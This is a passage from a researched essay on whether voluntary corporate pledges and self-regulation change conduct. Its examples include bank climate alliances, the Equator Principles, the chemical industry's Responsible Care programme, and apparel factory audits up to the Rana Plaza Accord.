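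This explains very well why the banks did not fulfil the pledge, but less well why they left, since a bank can stay in the alliance and keep lending to oil companies without losing any of that business. Levy and Kaplan answer that membership itself was becoming more burdensome. The rules were getting stricter, clients objected to having to supply information, and activists who pointed to continued fossil fuel lending had turned membership from an asset into a liability. In the model's terms, c and p were both rising.

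This view has some support. Some banks threatened to leave in 2022, when a UN campaign set stricter criteria for phasing out fossil fuels. But their worries were partly legal even then, and according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, American banks objected to stricter conditions in 2023 because they feared a clash with state laws against ESG policies. Stricter rules were harder for banks to accept partly because they gave opponents more to attack. If strict rules had been the main problem, the April 2025 vote should have kept HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the alliance.

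Barclays gave a different reason for leaving. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) quotes the bank as saying that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". Companies seldom give their least flattering motive in public, but this reason is believable. A bank that leaves first stands out much more than one that leaves after JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, so each exit made the next one easier.

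Most likely, political pressure set off the exits and the weak business case made them easy. A bank that had reorganised its lending around the pledge would have had more to lose by leaving. The episode is good evidence that companies abandon hollow commitments when keeping them becomes a burden. It gives little support to the idea that exposure alone is enough, since more than three years of exposure had not driven the banks out.

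The pledges the banks kept also suggest that they left the group for political reasons. All the departing banks except Wells Fargo appeared to be maintaining their own net-zero pledges, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability. Campaigners can check a bank's own pledge as easily as a joint one, so a bank that feared exposure would have had reason to drop both. Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between competitors, and leaving the group addressed that concern. Leaving didn't satisfy every opponent. In January 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was still threatening banks over their ESG commitments.

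The pledges that remain are weak. Researchers at the London School of Economics scored 36 of the world's largest banks on 77 indicators of climate policy, and the average bank met 18 percent of them, according to the TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*. About 95 percent of the scores had not changed in a year, and most of the banks that updated their policies had weakened their disclosures. The banks that left now set their own terms for these pledges, and no alliance remains to expel a bank that stops reporting.

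## The view that empty commitments can become real

The banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had probably changed little in their lending, so they had little to undo. But some scholars argue that once a company has made a hollow promise in public and hired people to oversee it, the promise may slowly come to govern what the company does, even if its leaders never intended that. If these scholars are right, critics who attack every hollow pledge may destroy some that would have become real.

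### How talk can bind the speaker

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that announcing ideals can lead a company to improve even if it never fully lives up to them. CSR stands for corporate social responsibility, and aspirational talk is what managers say about the company they hope to run. Critics usually accuse a company of hypocrisy when it falls short of the ideals it announces.

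*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three scholars, starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. When a priest pronounces a couple married, the words make them married. Austin distinguished uttering words from the force they carry, such as that of a promise or a warning, and from their effect on listeners. A company that publicly announces a sustainability policy signals that it means to act. The announcement counts as a promise whether or not the company keeps it, and its effect depends on how people respond to it, including the company's own staff.

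Christensen and colleagues set aside the question of sincerity because outsiders can rarely establish what a spokesperson believed, and an insincere promise still gives an employee or a campaigner something to quote. But their theory also allows for promises that lead nowhere. A pledge to become sustainable has no script that everyone knows, as a wedding does, and it may take years to carry out and can conflict with the company's other goals. They concede that people who demand action are rarely asking for more talk.

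Four years after the original defence of this view, *Tensions in Aspirational CSR Communication* (2017) noted that scholars were encouraging companies to use aspirational talk even though no empirical study supported the advice.

### Banks and the Equator Principles

In the early 2000s, campaigners targeted four large banks over the projects they financed, including logging and palm oil. In June 2003 those banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for social and environmental risk in project finance, the lending that pays for dams, mines and power stations. By May 2012 the standard had 77 adopters. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) traces how people talked about the standard. It draws on 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other observers, and on more than 750 coded documents from 2003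 to 2010.

At first the banks mostly described the standard as a success that was spreading fast and made good business sense. Campaigners replied that a bank could join by issuing a press release and then avoid the rules. Some interviewees explained that a bank could avoid them by inventing a lower risk category for a project, or by restructuring the deal as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not cover. One banker had met a signatory that was surprised to hear it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

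From 2007, the banks' documents increasingly discussed how thoroughly they applied the principles. The banks promised training, new procedures and public reporting, much as the campaigners had demanded. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment. A bank that repeats its critics' demands has indirectly admitted that it falls short, and its managers then have to close the gap or face embarrassment. Haack and colleagues expect the bank's conduct to change gradually as a result, a process called creeping commitment.

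Interviewees also told what Haack and colleagues call the Trojan horse story. In this account, the banks hired sustainability specialists to apply the principles, and the specialists then pressed for change in other parts of the business, sometimes with help from outside campaigners. Colleagues who cared mainly about profit resisted. One compliance specialist recalled that bankers first rejected the campaigners' demands for transparency as impossible but later accepted them. The most telling remarks came from banks that did not think signing was harmless and had stayed out because they feared the principles "may get out of control".

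Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people said rather than what banks did. Haack and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence of change inside individual banks and cannot tell whether criticism caused the new promises. The Trojan horse story appeared only twice in the documents, so it rests on interviews, some with people who had reason to think their own work mattered. Even the wording took about four years to change. A campaigner said banks usually resisted a demand for some years and then offered a much weaker version, such as "a working group or so".

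Press coverage improved as well. Negative articles fell from 65 percent of the general and trade press sample in 2004 to 31 percent in 2010. Haack and colleagues see this as part of a growing agreement between banks and their observers. But Meyer and Rowan's theory would also predict this improvement, since the banks may have won approval with new promises that were also for show.

### A government agency and a school

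András Tilcsik's field study *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) examined a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a budgeting procedure as a ritual. As the staff changed, the procedure became the way the agency actually worked.

Tim Hallett, a sociologist, spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school already professed accountability, but this had little to do with what happened in classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce it, teachers lost the freedom that this decoupling of policy from practice had given them, and they described the result as "turmoil". Recoupling can therefore put a policy into practice without making it a good one, and a school that follows its rules amid turmoil may teach no better than before.

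The cases of the agency and the banks suggest a common mechanism. Even a policy kept for show needs staff to fill in forms and answer questions from outside. People who take these jobs often believe in the policy already, or come to believe in it because their work and standing depend on it. They can then cite the organisation's public promise in arguments with colleagues, as safety staff at an AI developer might, and gain influence as more like-minded people join.

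The school fits this account less well. Its principal had the authority to enforce the rules from the start, so the change did not depend on a minor office slowly gaining power.

### Believers without power

Many companies have such an office and still don't carry out their policies. In their study of 17 multinationals, Crilly and colleagues matched companies in pairs and trios by industry and size. Each group had at least one company that carried out its social responsibility policy consistently and at least one that did so poorly or unevenly. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that went with each outcome.

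In three of the companies that fell short, the responsibility office was part of the communications or corporate relations department. One was a mining company whose head of compliance wanted his colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously. He told the researchers he would "love to see that", but the company judged everything by its finances and gave him few resources. He believed in the policy, as the mechanism requires, but had no power to carry it out.

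Three companies with consistent records had connected the office to their main business functions, and their managers largely agreed on what the company owed to society. However, not all of them had started with an empty promise. An executive at one, a chemicals company, explained that it had behaved this way for many years and wrote a formal policy only when it had to report. Someone who saw only the policy and the good conduct could easily think the policy came first.

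Crilly and colleagues cannot say how often hollow policies become real. They chose companies to include both outcomes, so the share that succeeded can't be used to estimate the rate among companies in general. They also say their method is poorly suited to studying change over time. Their closest example of a hollow policy becoming real is a bank that adopted its policy in 2004, had a mediocre record when they interviewed its executives, and later showed signs of better compliance.

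Tilcsik and Hallett could observe change, but each studied a single organisation, and in both the policy took hold. Cases where a policy stayed ceremonial may be underreported because they make less interesting articles. The two studies show that recoupling happens and help to explain how, but they don't show how often.

### The case for looking away at first

If empty commitments need time to become real, exposing them early may prevent that. Haack and Schoeneborn modeled this idea mathematically in *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*. They later published a fuller version with Dirk Martignoni, *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (2021).

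In the model, every company has no policy, a policy for show or a policy that it carries out. In each period, companies move between these states as a Markov chain, with probabilities that depend on whether outsiders can see what companies do. Haack and Schoeneborn compared industries where conduct was always visible, always hidden, hidden and then visible, or visible and then hidden. Real adoption was highest where conduct was hidden at first and visible later, provided that companies rarely went straight from no policy to a real one and seldom dropped a real policy once outsiders were watching.

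A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the order can matter. Suppose 100 companies are considering a costly standard. If outsiders can check from the start, 10 companies adopt it properly and 90 stay out, because critics would expose a hollow signature. If outsiders cannot check at first, 80 sign for show and 20 stay out. Checking then begins. Among the 20 that stayed out, 10 percent adopt the standard properly, which makes 2. The total depends on the share k of the 80 signers that decide to do the work instead of withdrawing:

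companies that carry out the standard = 80 × k + 2

If k is 30 percent, the total is 26, far better than the 10 reached with scrutiny from the start. If k is 5 percent, the total is only 6. The two approaches tie when k is 10 percent, which is also the rate among companies that never signed. Looking away therefore produces a higher total only if having signed makes a company more likely to do the work. Haack and Schoeneborn stress that the rate among signers can be very low, and a low rate is enough in this example too, provided the rate among non-signers is lower still.

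In a summary of the research, the University of Lausanne (2016) suggests that campaigners be lenient about greenwashing while few companies in an industry have real policies, since naming and shaming may backfire. Crilly and colleagues offer tentative support for this. The managers of one heavily targeted mining or energy company in their sample had united around a narrow view of its responsibilities, perhaps because the campaigns gave them a common enemy. Crilly and colleagues also warn that aggressive campaigning may push executives to follow the letter of the law and spend money on politics.

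Someone still has to start scrutinizing whether companies act on their commitments. According to the Lausanne summary, companies that have done so will demand transparency to set themselves apart from those that haven't. That may happen, but when most companies in an industry have signed for show, they have a reason to resist transparency.

The model also assumes that companies find it hard to back out. Haack and Schoeneborn support this assumption with the idea of moral entrapment, which came from the Equator study's evidence about talk. They acknowledge that their results still need empirical testing. The 2021 version more clearly limits the argument to cases where abandoning the practice is difficult and companies that sign for show are hypocritical rather than opportunistic. An outsider would struggle to tell those motives apart in advance.

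The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not meet the condition about leaving. Political pressure set off the exits, so the episode doesn't test what happens when outsiders start checking whether companies have kept a promise. But it shows that a large public pledge may bind few of its signatories.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of this view reply that a company with no intention of changing would also ask for patience. While nobody checks, a company that is learning and one that is stalling look much the same. Haack and Schoeneborn accept that adopting commitments for show can harm society in the short run. Those harmed may be people living beside a badly planned dam, and a bank's later reform can't undo what they have already suffered.

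A pledge can also postpone regulation. Legislators who believe an industry is dealing with a problem have less reason to pass a law, and the industry can point to its code when they propose one. The Equator Principles began as the banks' response to campaigners who had drawn up their own demands. The banks chose a standard with weak enforcement, and critics were still complaining about poor compliance years later. Nobody can know what law might have passed instead, so the size of this harm is uncertain. The risk of delay is still a serious objection to leaving an industry alone for several years.

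Too much talk may even alienate the employees on whom this view depends. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that when managers persuade themselves with their own rhetoric, employees may at first pay attention and scrutinize it. If the managers carry on in the same way, the tension between their words and conduct leads employees to disengage. On this account, a company has limited time to act on its promise before the employees who believed it become cynical.

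A commitment that has become real can become empty again. If new staff made it real, a new leader can replace them, cut their budget or move their office into the communications department. Reversal is harder once the policy has spread beyond the people hired to run it. At one energy company that Crilly and colleagues studied, most employees' pay depended partly on social performance, so a leader who wanted to abandon the policy would have had to change how most of the staff were paid.

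## The view that inspection and sanctions decide the outcome

That energy company built a small sanction into its policy by tying pay to social performance, so employees who ignored the policy earned less. Many economists expect a promise to fail without some penalty of this kind. They think the outcome depends on whether anyone checks what the company does and whether it loses anything by breaking its commitment, and that it matters little whether the commitment began as a show.

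The American chemical industry is an unusually good test of this view. Since the late 1980s, its main trade association has run a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members at first graded themselves and faced no real penalty, but later had to admit outside auditors. Chemical plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to the programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

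### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so an accident at a careless company hurt careful companies too. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, saw this as a collective action problem, in which every company gains from the industry's good name but would rather let the others pay for it.

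The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste handling. They prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

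Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

The association relied on gentler pressure. Chief executives of lagging companies were embarrassed in front of their peers at closed meetings, workshops spread knowledge of what worked, and the codes might gradually change what managers thought normal. Anyone who believes empty commitments can become real would expect the programme to succeed. Sceptics expected poor performers to join for cover and then do as little as possible.

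### Members against non-members

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of toxic emissions. Because some chemicals do far more harm than others, they divided each by its reportable quantity, the number of pounds whose accidental release triggers emergency action under federal law:

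toxicity-weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

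The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest. They also tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry, and they polluted more than other firms in the same branch. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during those years.

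Their figures for total emissions are more informative. From 1987 to 1989, the association's members and other firms cut emissions at about the same pace. From 1990, after statistical controls, the yearly rate of reduction rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 1.7 points among members. The programme's estimated effect on members' yearly rate of reduction is therefore −9.1 points, and this gap remained significant when the researchers compared each firm with its own past.

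Membership may not have slowed firms' improvement, however. King and Lenox suggest that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, non-members improved partly because of Responsible Care, and this benefit makes the programme look worse in the comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, in which case they had fewer easy cuts left to make than one would expect from their figures.

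In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also questioned how King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years. The estimates relied partly on a production ratio that plants reported to the government, and a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. More seriously, firms chose whether to join the programme, which could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, a firm that finds pollution hard to reduce may join for help, making the programme look worse than it is.

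To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, even though pressure in New Jersey gives that plant no direct reason to change its emissions. Such plants are members for reasons that have little to do with their own pollution, so they are a fairer test of what membership does. The method fails if the technology Dow installs in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked for this statistically, but no such check is conclusive.

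The final version of their study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so that increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. An earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, showed no average reduction among members, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some estimates. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain. It is much clearer that membership did not reduce pollution, since neither version nor the work of King and Lenox shows an average improvement that the programme could have caused.

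### What members gained

Membership could make pollution worse if it protected companies from pressure to improve. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, looked for such protection in workplace safety inspections. They focused on inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration plans in advance, because a plant's current performance does not trigger these. Members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors may have taken membership as a sign of good management, much as the judges in Edelman's research took an employer's complaints procedure as a sign of fair treatment. These inspectors were checking workplace safety, so their leniency cannot by itself explain higher emissions.

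The industry's reputation also improved. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had foreseen the danger that a chemical association can help its members by improving the public's view of pollution without reducing the pollution itself. A good reputation can't protect fishermen in the same way, because they run out of fish if they overfish.

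### Fewer accidents

The programme has a better record on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

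Much of that estimate depends on the statistical model. In the raw rates from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. Under the model, this is because members' plants were more dangerous to begin with, and without the programme they would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other firms. The result is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching can't correct for unrecorded dangers, but the smaller figure is easier to believe. It would still mean that members had roughly 30 percent fewer accidents than they would have had without the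 programme.

A programme without penalties might prevent accidents but not pollution because, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, a safer plant saves its owner money on liability and insurance. Much of the improvement also comes from managers paying attention, and a chief executive has a reason to pay attention if he or she must sign an annual report and face other chief executives. Cutting emissions, however, usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals on the register, so a company that spent the money gained little. If this is right, voluntary codes work best where a company already stands to lose from failing.

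The commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill recommended that offshore drillers set up a self-regulating body modelled on Responsible Care. At the time, nobody had tested whether the programme prevented accidents.

### Outside auditors

King and Lenox ended their study with some hope because the association was moving towards outside verification, which might let it identify dirty firms and penalise them. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), describes the history of that change. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary peer review, but the reviewers did not look for violations or measure emissions. By 2002 the law covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so companies could no longer stand out by doing them. That year the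 association announced compulsory certification under a new system. From 2005, accredited auditing firms had to examine each member's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the audits, and must renew their certificates every three years.

In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants. They found no statistically discernible effect. Their design has a clear advantage over the earlier studies because the association imposed certification on all its members at a known date, so firms could not choose when to certify, although they could still choose whether to belong.

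In the draft, which used a somewhat larger sample, Vidovic and colleagues compared emissions on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of the largest plants. On that measure, emissions fell after certification by about 46 percent at members' plants and 50 percent at other plants. A comparison of simple averages could have made certification look like a success. Average emissions fell from about 190,000 pounds a year to 120,000 at members' plants, but only from 98,000 to 80,000 at the others. A few enormous plants dominate these averages, and average emissions at members' plants were about ten times the median.

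*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents either.

The audit criteria probably explain much of this. A company had to show that it had a management system, with goals and procedures for meeting them, and that it was making progress. The program set no limit on its emissions, so a heavy polluter with good procedures could pass. Certification also added less because by 2005 government rules required most of the same work from members and non-members alike. These results are strong evidence that auditing a company's procedures does little to reduce its emissions. They don't show what auditors could achieve by measuring pollution directly and expelling companies that polluted too much. Factory audits do examine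 conditions on site, but they have their own difficulties.

### The industry's own figures

The association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent. It also reports that emissions intensity fell by 39 percent for sulphur oxides, 15 percent for nitrogen oxides and 14 percent for greenhouse gases, and that energy intensity fell by 5 percent. It adds that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits.

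These improvements may all be real, but the figures do not show that Responsible Care caused them, because the council gives none for chemical companies outside the association, which face the same environmental laws and can buy the same equipment. Figures for members alone would have been misleading in the programme's early years. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent between 1987 and 1996, so many members could truthfully have reported large reductions, even though progress had sped up among non-members rather than members.

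Changes in membership can also produce a trend. If a company with old, dirty plants leaves the association, the average for the remaining members improves even though no plant has changed. Most of the council's figures are for intensity rather than totals. A 14 percent fall in greenhouse gas intensity combined with a 20 percent rise in output would leave total emissions about 3 percent higher.

### Watching and threatening

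Responsible Care lacked both close inspection and penalties, so its record can't show which of them it needed more. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, could partly separate the two because they studied promises companies made to a government regulator. Under the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that reports its own violation can have some of the penalties reduced or waived if it promises to police itself from then on. Short and Toffel examined when such promises led to better compliance at industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

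Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when the facilities had volunteered. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, companies that began policing themselves only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve. Short told the magazine that coercion turns a question of honesty into a game of cat and mouse. She doubts that voluntary regulation can last unless some people in the company simply want to do the right thing. James Salzman, a law professor and former environmental manager at the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, agreed that internal audits need senior managers' support, which they are less likely to give "at gunpoint".

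King and Lenox had concluded almost the opposite, that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge. The two pairs disagree partly because they could observe different things. Every facility in Short and Toffel's sample answered to a regulator that could punish it, whether or not it had received a threat. Their results show that close watching helps when a regulator can already impose penalties, but provide little evidence about watching by people who have no power to punish. Short thinks activists could serve as "another source of surveillance", which seems plausible, but the study did not test it.

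King and Lenox did not observe any sanctions. Their data show that a programme without penalties failed to reduce pollution, but not that penalties would have made it work. They drew that conclusion from the nuclear power industry, where a federal regulator backed peer inspections, and offered it as a hypothesis. The two positions are compatible if a company must expect both that someone will notice a breach and that it will suffer a loss as a result, which is the assumption behind multiplying p by L in the four-cost model.

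The model explains the finding about threats less well, since a threat should raise L and make compliance more attractive. One possible reason is that a company that signs to escape punishment has most of what it wanted once the regulator accepts its signature. Another is that regulators threaten the companies they trust least, which might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel controlled for a company's past compliance, which partly addresses this second possibility. But an inspector may know things about a plant that its record does not show, so the harm done by threats is less certain than the benefit of being watched.

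Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel emphasise whether a company wants to obey the law for its own sake, and a repeat offender may not. It may also lack the money or skilled staff to run a compliance programme, even if its managers are sincere. The two explanations are hard to separate in the study, but they call for different remedies. Closer inspection may get an unwilling company to comply, but it won't supply the engineers a struggling one needs. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement for either kind of company. Responsible Care had attracted firms that were dirtier than average and then left them to assess themselves, though high emissions are not the same as breaking the law.

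## Did exposure and audits improve factory conditions?

Clothing and shoe brands have been scrutinised in more ways than chemical companies under Responsible Care. They faced newspaper exposés in the 1990s, then sent auditors into their suppliers' factories and, after a building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, signed contracts that trade unions could enforce. Throughout, their supplier codes of conduct have made much the same promise, that the separate companies making their goods will obey labour law and keep their workers safe.

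### Nike and the campaigns of the 1990s

Nike designed and marketed shoes but hired other companies to make them. When activists and reporters described low pay and abuse at its Indonesian suppliers in the early 1990s, its managers answered that Nike did not employ those workers. Nike wrote a code of conduct in 1992, but the reports continued. In 1996 *Life* magazine printed a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football. A year later someone leaked an audit of a Vietnamese supplier that Nike had commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The audit had found chemical levels up to 177 times the local legal limit in parts of the plant. These findings embarrassed Nike only after newspapers reported them.

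In May 1998 Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". He promised higher minimum ages, American air-quality standards and outside monitors, but did not promise to raise pay.

In Indonesia, however, pay had already risen. To separate the effect of anti-sweatshop campaigns from that of a steep rise in the minimum wage, Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in targeted regions and industries with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. In an earlier version, they found that the campaigns and the minimum wage together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50 percent. The campaigns account for only part of that increase, but Harrison and Scorse still describe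 their effect as large in the published study.

In *Improving the conditions of workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) report that higher minimum wages reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns, however, had no significant effect on employment in textiles, footwear and apparel, where demand was growing. Investment and profits fell at targeted firms, and smaller plants were more likely to close, but surviving plants hired enough people to offset the closures.

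This is the best evidence so far that exposure can change conduct without a formal sanction. The demand was simple, which probably helped. Campaigners could compare payslips with the legal minimum wage, and a few famous brands bought from these plants and could insist that the plants pay it. Reporters would find it much harder to notice a locked fire door or an overloaded column before people die.

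### Auditors in the factories

Nike answered its critics with a large monitoring programme. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, analysed its audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. They concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results, even though Nike had put substantial money and staff into it. Conditions improved significantly where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and raise quality and efficiency. An auditor can record 70-hour weeks, but if the factory is behind on an order because it plans badly, the long hours will probably recur the next month.

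Nike later promoted lean manufacturing, which organises production to cut waste and delay, among its clothing suppliers. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries, comparing those that adopted the method with those that didn't. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in noncompliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and hours. It had no effect on health and safety; the better scheduling that reduces overtime doesn't provide physical protections such as fire escapes.

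Many audits were also unreliable. Cornell industrial relations professor Sarosh Kuruvilla and his colleague Jason Judd reported that more than half of 31,652 factory audits in China and India over seven years relied on falsified or unreliable information, according to The Fashion Law. The unreliable audits showed people working fewer hours. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Kuruvilla's book describes a consulting industry in China that coaches factories to pass audits even when working conditions don't meet the code.

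Better audit scores may therefore reflect better coaching. In *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Loui and colleagues studied the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home products retailer. Factories with higher audit scores did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security, nor did factories that sold a larger share of their output to the brand or had supplied it for longer.

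Audit results also depend on who the auditors are and who pays them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male and when one of its members had audited the factory before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, which would explain the first result. Differences between factories explain the training result less well, since an auditor's training does not change how safe a factory is. The question of who pays also arises for the outside evaluators that some AI companies let test their models.

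Even an accurate audit changes little if it has no consequences for the factory. Distelhorst and Locke found in *Does Compliance Pay?* that when a factory came into compliance with a buyer's standards, its orders rose by only about 4 percent on average. For a supplier with thin profit margins, that may not cover the cost of complying.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) used ratings of more than 1,000 suppliers to the retailer Gap from 2010 to 2019 to test whether failing an audit led factories to improve. Gap based each rating on the factory's audit score, so comparing factories just below the passing score with nearly identical ones just above it isolates the effect of failing. At first Gap treated a failing grade mainly as an occasion to work with the supplier, and factories that narrowly failed improved no more than those that narrowly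 passed. After Gap added the threat of penalties, failing led to better compliance.

This supports the view that inspections need the threat of a penalty to work. It is stronger evidence than the early studies of Responsible Care, which couldn't test the effect of penalties because the program had none. But Amengual and Distelhorst measured compliance through later audits, and a factory that may lose its customer has more reason to fake its records, so some of the improvement could come from falsified records or from coaching workers on what to tell auditors.

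### A certificate in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, on August 20, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent and safe workplaces, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*.

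RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, had subcontracted the audit. It said that the factory complied when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true, since an auditor could have seen every extinguisher in place and certified a factory that had none a week later. A competent inspector would have been less likely to miss barred windows.

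The German discount retailer KiK, a major customer, had also commissioned audits. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, KiK said that an outside firm had checked the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings remained. KiK said it had therefore placed its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith". If KiK was sincere, the audits had given it a reason to stop worrying about a dangerous building. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the SA8000 certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, much as American employers cite their complaints procedures in court.

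A safety audit should check whether people could escape a fire, however it began. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* recounts that some people in the industry blamed sabotage for the fire. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, but arson doesn't explain why workers could not get out.

Defenders of private audits can reasonably reply that abolishing them would not bring in government inspectors. Many governments inspect very little, and garment and electronics factories from Vietnam to Honduras are more likely to see a private auditor than a government inspector, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*. The research also suggests ways to improve the audits, such as better training, new auditors at each visit and payment by the buyer. These changes would probably expose more violations, but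 they would not oblige the buyer to act on them.

### A contract that unions could enforce

On April 23, 2013, workers at Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Dhaka with several garment factories inside, saw cracks in the walls and raised the alarm, but managers told them the building was safe. It collapsed the next morning and killed at least 1,134 people. Three weeks later, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and a group of clothing brands agreed to the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It began with 43 brands from 13 countries, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*, and eventually had more than 200.

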